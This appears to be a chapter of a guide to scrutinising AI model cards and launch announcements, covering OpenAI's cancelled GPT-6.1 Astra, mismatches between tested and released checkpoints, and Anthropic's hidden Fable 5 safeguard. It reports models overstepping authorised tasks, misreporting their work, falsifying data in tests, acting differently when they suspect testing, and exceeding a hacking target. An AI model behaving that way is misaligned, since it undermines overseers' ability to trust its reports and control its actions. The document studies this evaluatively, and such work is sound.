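OpenAI could have prevented the confusion over Astra. Limited computing capacity may explain why the company rationed access, but not why it described the rationing so poorly. It knew how large the model was and which products each plan would include, and it could have written "in Work and Codex" in the announcement.

Anthropic had much less choice in June because it could not overrule the export controls or tell which users they covered. A company that already checked users' nationality might have kept some of them online, but it would have been odd to build such a system before the rule existed.

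GPT-5.6 falls in between. The government requested the delay but did not order it, so OpenAI shares responsibility. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a request hard to refuse, and outsiders can't tell how much pressure there was unless one side publishes the exchange.

### Decisions not to release

OpenAI alone decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and that decision is the hardest of the five to check. A developer normally publishes a model card because it is releasing a model. If it decides against release, it may publish nothing beyond what the law requires.

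The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from the press. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news on September 28 and OpenAI then confirmed it to Reuters. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users about its work. The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive.

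OpenAI's regular records are little help. The release notes through October 30 list GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the change log of the Astra card, as of October 20, does not mention it either. OpenAI may have documented it elsewhere, such as in a later model's card. The version numbers are also confusing, because OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, the day after the news broke.

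Jain's explanation is believable, since cancelling a flagship model is expensive and embarrassing, but it is hard to connect to a published rule. The framework's thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not a model that oversteps its task or misreports its work. The closest provision requires OpenAI's safeguards to keep working if a High or Critical model tends to undermine them. Jain's quoted remarks include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether GPT-6 Astra had passed the same tests comfortably.

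In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The lack of a record of the decision strengthens his case. Critics of GPT-6 Astra's release can argue with the test results in its card, but anyone assessing the cancellation of Astra 6.1 has only a few quotations.

The missing results would be useful to other readers as well as OpenAI's critics. If developers publish cards only for models they release, readers mostly see tests that the models passed. The results for GPT-6.1 Astra would show which tests can stop a launch, helping readers judge how much it means when the next model passes them.

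## Checking whether the model tested is the model released

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra rested largely on test results, as most release decisions do. These results support a decision only if the tested model is close enough to the released one. Developers often test a different version, sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger, and usually disclose this somewhere in the model card. The reader has to find the disclosure and judge whether the difference matters for a particular result.

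### Why developers test other versions

Developers test earlier checkpoints mainly because they keep training a model until shortly before launch, and tests that involve people can take weeks. OpenAI (2024) reports in its card for the reasoning model o1 that outside experts probed a series of snapshots from October until early December 2024. The model came out on December 5. Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened a near-final version of a smaller model, o3-mini, to public attack on January 4, 2025, almost four weeks before release. Waiting for the final checkpoints would have forced OpenAI to delay both launches or cut the testing short.

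Developers also have a safety reason to test a stronger configuration than the one they sell. A test for dangerous capabilities should show the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, and refusals hide this. On one 60-question OpenAI test of the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%.

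Developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the product would refuse. These versions don't always score higher, so OpenAI had good reason to test both. Astra did better than a helpful-only version at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.40 against 0.35), but slightly worse in a test about which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter (0.42 against 0.45).

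Effort settings and tools can also make the tested configuration stronger. When Astra broke into a browser and an operating system for OpenAI's experts, it was running at "Ultra" reasoning effort with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work on parts of a task). That set-up is sensible for testing what an attacker with a large budget could do, but a customer on an ordinary setting shouldn't expect the same performance.

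Evaluators sometimes test configurations that customers cannot buy. The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves maths problems without writing out its reasoning. It put the model's "time horizon", the length of problem it can solve half the time, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has no plans to offer a mode without reasoning. The result is still useful because a model that can do more without written reasoning can also do more that a monitor reading its reasoning would miss.

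### Finding the disclosure and reading its wording

OpenAI has put its general statement about which model was tested in a section called "Scope of testing", and Anthropic in one called "Model evaluations". Exceptions are often far from that statement, in a footnote or in the paragraph on a single outside tester. Searching the whole card for "checkpoint", "snapshot", "near-final", "helpful-only" and "production" should find most of them.

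A disclosure's wording determines how much readers can learn from it. In the o1 card, OpenAI warned that the production model's exact results "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. This is true of nearly every AI product, so readers learn very little from it. The warning doesn't identify which results came from a different checkpoint, and OpenAI gives no measurement to support "slightly".

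Anthropic states in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that every result comes from the final snapshots unless the card specifies otherwise. This is much better, because it commits Anthropic to a definite claim about each unmarked result, which would be false if the result came from an earlier snapshot. The disadvantage is that a reader has to check the description of each test for an exception.

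Testing the final snapshot confirms only the weights, and the configuration can also differ from the one released. Anthropic used either Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards, or Fable 5, which has them, depending on the test, and said it had clearly noted which one it used. But it mislabeled Fable as Mythos on figures in three sections on coding and office automation, and corrected them two days after publication. The error probably misled few people, since the two perform alike when no safeguard triggers, but it would have been serious in the chapter on hacking.

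The o3-mini card has the most informative of the three wordings. OpenAI (2025) names two checkpoints, a near-final one and the one it launched, and explains that the launched one had small improvements on the same base model. It used the near-final checkpoint for red teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, and for two persuasion tests that involved people. All other tests used the launched model. OpenAI still warns that production results may vary, but here the warning accompanies specific information instead of replacing it.

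The o3-mini list also shows that OpenAI sensibly ran the slow tests that need people early and the automated tests, which are much easier to repeat, on the launched model. A reader can apply the same standard to other cards and be more suspicious when a developer relies on an old checkpoint for automated tests it could have rerun.

### How readers discovered the problem with o1

OpenAI adopted the clearer wording for o3-mini after a confusing episode with o1. The o1 card reported that o1 did worse on hacking challenges than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 46% of those at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

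Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, pointed out that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version". He wrote that the released model should be better than the checkpoint used for the machine-learning scores, and that he wasn't sure why the company hadn't explained this better.

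In another thread, Roon said that OpenAI had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Someone asked why the company didn't test the current version and revise the card. He answered that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do.

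The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had finished a draft about OpenAI's o1 system card when he realised that many of the results were not for the released model (*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*). He sent OpenAI the draft on December 11 and asked which parts of the card applied to o1. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13.

In the PDF dated December 5, OpenAI described the tested model as "near-final" in the last sentence of the introduction to the dangerous-capability tests. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the difference in the card was therefore a little unfair. But a reader couldn't tell from that sentence that the tested version was weaker, or what OpenAI had changed afterwards.

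The web version includes a list of checkpoints that the PDF lacks. OpenAI (2024) says in a footnote that it added the list on December 19, two weeks after launch. The date at the top of the page is still December 5, so a reader who skips the footnotes would assume the list was there from the start.

| Tests of o1 | Version named in the PDF of December 5 | Version named in the web card |
|---|---|---|
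| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias | None | Release version |
| Safety of the written reasoning | Answers from o1-preview | Release version in the list, but answers from o1-preview in the text |
| Dangerous capabilities | "Near-final" | Near-final checkpoint |
| Outside red teaming | "Various snapshots" | Near-final checkpoint in the list, but "various snapshots" in the text |
| METR's tests of o1 as an agent | "An earlier checkpoint" | "An earlier checkpoint" |

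Mowshowitz read the card carefully for hours and still made two mistakes about which version was tested. He assumed that the refusal tests were also run on the old checkpoint, which seemed to explain why o1 did no better than o1-preview on the harder ones (0.92 against 0.934). According to the list, OpenAI ran them on the release version, so the lack of improvement was real. He also assumed that METR tested the final o1, although both versions of the card describe an earlier checkpoint.

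Even the corrected card is not fully consistent. OpenAI lists the tests of o1's written reasoning under the release version, but the text describes a search for deception in about 100,000 answers from o1-preview. It then says 0.17% of "o1's responses" were flagged, though that figure is a result for o1-preview. The passage may be left over from the earlier model's card.

The list was also out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on December 17, and it notes in another footnote that the card doesn't cover that version. A customer who started using the improved model that week was using neither of the two checkpoints OpenAI lists as tested.

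### Did the earlier results still apply?

Testing a weaker checkpoint than the one released does little harm when the scores are used for marketing, since customers lose nothing if the product is better than advertised. It matters more in a danger assessment, where the developer is trying to show that a model can't do something. A low score from a weaker model is poor evidence that a stronger one can't do it. OpenAI describes its dangerous-capability results as a lower bound even for the model it tested. Mowshowitz objected that a safety decision needs an upper bound.

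Roon's distinction between certifying a model and showing it off therefore counts against OpenAI. A certification is worth much less if the tests were run on an earlier version of the model, whereas a benchmark score in an advertisement can be a few weeks old without misleading anyone much.

In its formal answer, given with the list of checkpoints, OpenAI said that the base model had stayed the same after the near-final checkpoint and that o1's later improvements in following formats and instructions were incremental. It had determined that the earlier results were "applicable" to the improved model.

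This is a reasonable answer for tests of knowledge, because practice in following instructions is unlikely to teach a model much virology. Its answers to biology questions should be about as dangerous as before. OpenAI had also tested a version of o1 without the final safety training, and to be cautious, its Safety Advisory Group gave the released model the same risk ratings as that version.

The answer is much weaker for hacking and other agent tasks, where a model has to use tools correctly over many steps. OpenAI explained in the card that o1 trailed o1-preview on the hacking challenges largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. The improvement that OpenAI called incremental was in this same skill, so the released model could well have scored higher than the tested checkpoint, and nobody outside the company could tell by how much.

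METR found something similar. With a simple harness, the o1 checkpoint it tested did worse than a public model on a set of agent tasks. METR then adapted the harness slightly, for instance by having the model choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 beat the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which METR had run with the simple harness, and did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools properly. When such errors cause most of the failures, a model that gets modestly better at following formats could score much higher.

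The mistake probably didn't put a dangerous model on the market. OpenAI rated o1 "Low" for cybersecurity, but it had given the same rating to o1-preview, which scored higher. Its rules at the time allowed the release of models rated up to "Medium", so the final o1 would have been barred only if its true rating was two levels higher. Mowshowitz thought "Medium" might be the right rating in more areas than OpenAI had found, but he would have been surprised by "High". He was more worried that the same combination of errors would one day lead a company to release a model that should have been rated "High".

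OpenAI could have settled the question by repeating the hacking tests on the release version. There were a little over a hundred challenges, a computer could run them, and two weeks passed between the launch and when OpenAI added the list. For o3-mini, it did run the automated tests on the launched model. For the other tests, it claimed only that its "risk recommendations" remained valid. That is easier to defend than claiming that the old results apply, because a score can change somewhat without changing the risk level.

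To judge similar claims in other cards, a reader can check what the developer changed after the test, whether those changes could affect the result, and how close the score was to the danger threshold. A score far below the threshold would stay there after a small improvement, but a score just below it might not, so in that case the final model needs a new test.

### When the announced model is stronger than the one on sale

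Announcements can also overstate what customers will get. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Other models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, then tested the public version and found that it solved about 10%.

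Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer. The two might also have used different sets of problems, because Epoch had expanded the collection since December. These explanations could all be true without OpenAI having invented its score. OpenAI had said in its December presentation that the 25% came from settings that used a lot of computation, and its chart also showed a lower figure close to Epoch's.

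ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a test of abstract reasoning, had evaluated a version of o3 before the December announcement and could compare it with the one released. It said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. These differences make it unlikely that the change in the problem set explains the whole gap. OpenAI staff also said they had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

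The December score was therefore probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but it was a bad prediction of how the released model would score. This was partly because OpenAI announced the result four months before release, when it couldn't yet know exactly what it would sell. It could still have published a new FrontierMath score for the released model in April, next to the old one.

Meta's case is harder to excuse, because it announced and released the model at the same time. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a very high ranking on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranking belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, which was different from the version developers could download. Meta mentioned the experimental version in the announcement, but a reader who looked only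 at the ranking would have assumed that it applied to the released model.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower. The customised version was particularly well suited to a leaderboard based on people's preferences, because a friendlier style can win votes without making a model better at coding or mathematics.

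Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied this, but his denial didn't address the leaderboard version, which Meta had acknowledged using. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had left Meta by then and was critical of its direction, and he hadn't led the Llama team. But his remark fits what LMArena found, and it suggests that readers should check the version behind every score in an announcement, not just the most prominent one.

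### How developers disclose versions in 2026

Anthropic's default rule and its choice between two named configurations work well for a release like Fable and Mythos, whose products share weights. In the Astra card, OpenAI lists various model versions alongside individual tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had access to a "near-final, representative version". SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. Gray Swan tested a checkpoint with safeguards on.

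These labels matter for interpreting SecureBio's results in the card. Its best-known result, 57.8% on a test of practical virology, came from the pre-release checkpoint and excluded the questions Astra refused. SecureBio used the helpful-only checkpoint to test how well Astra could reproduce published biological AI models, and it reached 83% of the published performance. The two figures can't be combined to show what an ordinary customer could do, because they describe different versions and neither describes Astra with its production safeguards.

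OpenAI handles one set of tests particularly well because it identifies which version users get by default. It placed Astra in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and counted how often the model did something harmful, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval, and labels the version with the policy as the default.

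| Share of tests with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, Sol caused harm more than five times as often as Astra. With the policy, it did so less than three times as often. The first comparison is better for judging how much the model itself has improved, and the second for deciding whether to upgrade. OpenAI reports both here, but it ran its deception tests only without the standard instructions that its products give the model to discourage such behaviour. The rates of deception in ChatGPT may therefore be lower.

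The scores a model card lists for older models need the same scrutiny as the new model's scores. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. In one test, a user tries to trick a model acting as a maths tutor into revealing an answer that the system message tells it to withhold. GPT-4o resisted 33% of the time in the o1 card and 62% in the o3-mini card eight weeks later. OpenAI explains that it had meanwhile trained GPT-4o to give system messages priority. Comparing o3-mini with the older GPT-4o score would have made the new model's improvement look much larger.

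Outside testers don't always know how closely their access matches the product. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through the interface available to customers, summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% were absent. The institute warned that if this also happened after launch, it could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries.

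Apollo's result is the hardest of these to apply to the released model. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often showed signs of knowing it was being tested, so Apollo didn't treat the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour. To accept the word "representative", readers have to trust that later changes made no difference to the result. OpenAI described such changes for o1 and o3-mini, but it doesn't do so in the passage on Apollo's tests of Astra, so readers can't judge whether the changes were likely to affect the model's honesty.

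## Comparing the announcement with the card and the product

A developer can describe a model differently in the announcement and the card, even if it tests the same model it sells. To find the differences, a reader can make a table with a row for each claim and columns for the announcement, the card and the product. The most useful rows cover safeguards, test scores, comparisons with rivals and access. Developer documentation and help pages are a better starting point for the product column than trying out the model, because a few trial requests seldom trigger a safeguard that rarely activates.

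The reader then marks whether each claim is missing from one document, stronger in one than in the other, or contradicted by the product. A web post needn't repeat all 319 pages of the Fable and Mythos card, but a gap is a fault when a customer who read only the announcement would misunderstand what they were buying.

The table below compares Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 with the card and the developer documentation at launch. "Distillation" means training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities.

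| Claim | Announcement | Card or documentation | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safeguards | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | The same three, plus frontier AI development | Missing from the announcement |
| Notice to users | Notice of every fallback | No notice for frontier AI development, where there was no fallback | Stronger in the announcement |
| Flagged requests | Opus 4.8 answers automatically | The API refuses unless the programmer opts in to fallback | Contradicted by the API |
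| How often safeguards trigger | Under 5% of sessions on average | 20.9% of attempts at one coding test | Stronger in the announcement |
| Sessions without a fallback | Performance effectively the same as Mythos 5 | Deliberately weaker for some AI development requests | Contradicted by the card |

The two trigger rates can both be right, because the announcement gives an average over all kinds of use, while the higher rate comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done through a command line. Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 84.3% and the older Opus 4.8 82.7%. The safeguards therefore removed most of Fable's lead over Opus on this test, and a company buying Fable for similar work should expect more than 5% of its sessions to fall back.

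The difference over flagged requests affects programmers most. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the opt-in fallback didn't work on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so customers there had to set up the retry in their own software.

### The safeguard missing from the announcement

Anthropic promised in the announcement to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but discussed only three. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out that the fourth was on page 13 of the card. Even the card's executive summary gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of what the safeguards cover.

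Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the original passage at length. The safeguard limited Fable's help with developing frontier models, such as building software for a model's first long stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, or machine learning chips. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would make Fable itself less effective, that users would not see the limits, and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model".

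Anthropic listed three examples of how it might do this: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. Outsiders can't tell from the passage which it used. If it used fine-tuning, some requests would have gone to slightly different weights from those of Mythos 5, despite the announcement's claim that the two were the same underlying model.

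Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable about as much as the average customer, roughly 30% of their traffic would have been affected. AI developers probably use it much more than average, which would make their share lower, but still higher than 0.03%.

The safeguard missing from the announcement also made other statements in it misleading or false. Anthropic told customers it would inform them of every fallback. This was literally true, because the hidden safeguard involved no fallback, but a reader would naturally conclude that Fable always gave notice when a new safeguard intervened. The claim that Fable matched Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback was also false for sessions in which Anthropic had deliberately weakened Fable's answers.

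In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed the safeguard in the card on launch day, which is where critics learned about it. The safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic, so outsiders might never have found it by using the model. But the word "each" made the announcement wrong, and Anthropic could have avoided the error with one extra sentence.

### The objections and Anthropic's reasons

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur,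 who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, was concerned for researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

The strongest objection was to the secrecy. A researcher whom the model refuses can use another one, but a researcher who gets a deliberately weak answer may spend days on it or conclude that the idea doesn't work. Understanding AI reported a similar worry about academic benchmarks. Someone measuring how well Fable does AI research could have unknowingly published a score for the weakened version.

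Anthropic restricted this kind of work out of a serious concern about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker protections. It also noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. This second reason is commercial as well as safety-related, which helps explain why Ball and others were suspicious.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic's policy got safety backwards. He wrote that if the company with the best model wants to slow AI down, it should stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. He is right that the policy increased Anthropic's advantage over other developers. But his proposal wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing, as he claimed it would, because rivals could use the model to overtake Anthropic. Howard opposes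 slowing AI down, so he was mainly testing whether Anthropic's position was consistent.

Anthropic gave its reasons for hiding the safeguard only after the backlash, in a statement from its developer account that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower, which let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that trigger a safeguard).

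This makes sense as engineering, but it leaves out how people discover false positives. The reporter at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" on June 10 and saw it fall back to Opus. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Users could spot and report this mistake because the biology safeguard was visible. If the hidden safeguard had made a similar mistake, the user would have seen only a poor answer from Fable, and Anthropic would have had to find the error itself.

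### The reversal and what Anthropic changed in the card

Late on June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. The API would return a reason for the refusal, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives.

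The change removed the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing these requests altogether. People who objected only to the secrecy got what they wanted, but Lambert and Neyshabur could still lose Fable's help with some of their work.

Anthropic amended the card on June 11 and listed four related changes in its change log:

- It rewrote the description of the safeguard in the introduction to say that it triggers a fallback to an Opus model.
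- It removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, calling it "no longer relevant".
- It deleted the word "further" from the same section, because the safeguard no longer differed in kind from Fable's others.
- It marked the concerns in the model welfare chapter as applying to the earlier version.

The change log is much better than replacing the text without comment, but the amended card is still a poor record of what Anthropic released on June 9. The new description omits the estimate of 0.03% of traffic and the three possible methods, and the log doesn't mention either omission. A reader who wants the original wording has to find an old copy or a quotation such as Willison's.

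The removal of the footnote is more troubling. It came from a section on the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. In it, Anthropic discussed the model's alignment under the first version of the safeguard, which was directly relevant because that version deliberately made Fable less useful to some of those developers. The footnote may not matter for the current product, but it still matters to anyone assessing the original release decision.

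Anthropic kept one account of the first version, on page 250 in the chapter on model welfare, where few people checking what Fable could do would think to look. Anthropic explains that the safeguard changed Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model, though Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

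Anthropic didn't correct the announcement. A copy from after July 1 still lists only three new safeguards, and the only edit note, dated June 9, is about a credit to a biotechnology company. Anthropic could easily have added the missing safeguard to the list, since it now works like the others.

### When the visible version reached users

A promise to change a product doesn't show when the change took effect. On June 10, Anthropic said the visible fallback would start "this week" and that, a few days later, one API feature would begin to include the reason for a refusal. In its June 11 change log, Anthropic wrote that it had already updated the safeguard. The June 12 suspension then took Fable offline until July 1.

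The technical record doesn't settle the date. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a refusal category called "frontier_llm", which covers help with competing AI models, but the developer release notes for June and July don't announce it. The June 9 entry introduces a different category, for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and describes the existing cybersecurity and biology categories as unchanged.

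PulseAugur's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with enhanced background sessions and bug fixes*, an automated digest of software updates, lists a June 9 version of Anthropic's Python library that adds the "frontier_llm" category. The reversal came a day later, so Anthropic may have planned a visible refusal for some cases from the start. But a library can include a category before the service returns it, so this doesn't prove that any user saw such a refusal on June 9.

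Some users probably had the visible version for a day or two before the suspension, but most probably first had a chance to see it in July. The main evidence is Anthropic's statements. Anyone who tested Fable on AI development tasks between June 9 and 12 should treat the results with caution and, if possible, repeat them.

The safeguard was still in use in September, but by then the billing had changed. At launch, Anthropic told programmers it would not charge for a request refused before Fable produced any output. According to a later Anthropic help page, the company does charge for such refusals when they come from the biology, distillation or frontier development safeguards, and it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks. The page adds that these categories have Anthropic's lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

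### Weakened answers and redirected requests

Some news reports described the first version of the safeguard incorrectly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. According to the original card, Fable answered these requests itself, but less effectively. The second version replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus, and Engadget seems to have combined the two.

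A customer redirected to Opus 4.8 can find out roughly how good the answers should be, because Anthropic has published test results for that model. There were no such results for a weakened Fable. Checking which model had answered wouldn't have revealed the weakening, because the model was still Fable.

Products sometimes redirect users to another model without telling them. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages, especially emotional ones. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a system that sent individual sensitive messages to another model. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked, but it didn't alert users when it switched.

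OpenAI had written in a blog post earlier that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The general policy was public, and protecting people in distress is a good reason for it. But subscribers had picked a model by name, and most would not have read the post. A short notice beside each redirected answer would have told them which model wrote it.

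Programmers who use Fable with automatic fallback can detect redirection because each API response names the model that produced it. They need to check every response, because after one request in a conversation falls back, the API may send later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour without the marker that normally shows the switch. Software that checks only for the marker would count those answers as Fable's.

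### "The world's most intelligent and aligned model"

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in its announcement as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but in the model card it concluded only that Astra was more aligned than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in the announcement, OpenAI also called Astra "our most aligned model", which is much closer to the card's conclusion.

A claim to be the best in the world needs comparisons with other companies' models. OpenAI lists six alignment results in the announcement, and only one includes another company's model. The table shows the four results most useful for comparison. Lower figures are better, and a dash means OpenAI gave no result.

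| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use safety | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.00% | 0.29% | – | – |
| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking test | 0.0% | 48.2% | – | – |
| Misleading claims about its own abilities | 4.2% | 12.2% | – | – |

The computer-use result is good but limited evidence that Astra behaves better than Fable 5.1. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour and ran all the models in the same generic harness, without the extra protections it normally gives its own users. Astra's rate of bad outcomes was about a quarter of Fable 5.1's. But OpenAI designed the test, and a model can behave well when operating a computer and still mislead people in conversation. The other results show that Astra improved on Sol, but not whether Fable 5.1 would have done better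 or worse.

Critics also asked how anyone could measure "alignment" as a single quantity. Roon, the OpenAI employee who had discussed the o1 tests, agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, but said Astra was in a real sense more aligned than Sol. The evidence supports him on that, since OpenAI found that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol in simulations based on its employees' coding work. This is a smaller improvement than the fall from 48.2% to zero in the hacking test, but probably a better guide to everyday use.

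The zero is harder to interpret. OpenAI built the hacking test in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and a model that never goes beyond its target may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised the test. On one measure in the card, Astra said 9.6% of the time that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting in the announcement as well as the card that Astra is harder to monitor. But that difficulty also makes "most aligned" harder to defend, because outsiders have less chance of seeing why Astra behaved well.

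OpenAI's description of Astra as "most intelligent" has a similar weakness. It is defensible on some measures but wrong on at least one well-known overall ranking. OpenAI's own results show Astra ahead on many tests of mathematics, coding and computer use. They also show it scoring 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Opus 5 at 63.1.

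In the summary of its June card, Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 shows more aligned behaviour than other developers' models, again based on its own tests. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because Astra was released almost three months later. But when each company comes out ahead in its own tests, a customer should give more weight to comparisons run by someone else.

OpenAI makes a more accurate claim in the announcement's section on computer use, where it says Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested. The published figures support this narrower claim.

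## Tracing what was changed after publication

Developers edit both announcements and model cards after publication, so a comparison between the two holds only for the versions compared. OpenAI changed at least eight scores in the GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours of posting it. It restored five of them over the next two days, and didn't note either round of changes in the post. Anyone who copied a score on launch evening may have one that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

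### How to find and sort the changes

Readers can start with the change log, a dated list of amendments in the document itself. Anthropic and OpenAI put theirs near the front of their cards. Announcements often have no change log, and a developer can also change a card without logging it. A reader needs an older copy to find a silent edit, which is a change with no notice in the document.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, stores dated snapshots of web pages. A snapshot is strong evidence because the developer doesn't control it, but it captures only one moment. If a score differs between snapshots taken at 3:11 and 5:20, the developer changed it between those times, possibly more than once. Anyone can ask the archive to save a page. Old links can also help. Anthropic seems to give each version of a card its own address, and its Claude Sonnet 4.6 card links to the Claude Opus 4.6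 card at two different addresses.

A file-comparison program can then list the differences between two copies. The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, is a good test because Anthropic published the first version without a change log and added one later. The passage on how the company chose the model's safety level has three changes: "model card" became "system card", the word "frontier" was added to a commitment, and there is a new link to a risk report. Anthropic lists all three in the log, which is a good sign, though this comparison covers only one passage. The program will also flag differences that don't matter. The log takes up a page, so every later page number went up by one and nearly every line of the table of contents looks different.

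Most changes fit one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The old text was wrong when the developer published it | Opus 4.6's score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, went from 70.7% to 70.6% |
| Update | The old text was right, but the product has changed | A new description of a Fable 5 safeguard, after Anthropic replaced the safeguard |
| Addition | New information, with nothing withdrawn | Results on WebArena, a web-browsing test, in the Opus 4.5 card |
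| Removal | The developer deleted something without replacing it | A chart that OpenAI took out of the Astra card |

The difference between a correction and an update matters most, because only a correction means that the old text was misleading from the start. Most changes don't affect a conclusion, such as which model is better or how dangerous one is, but each change is worth checking for this.

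### File hashes and automatic trackers

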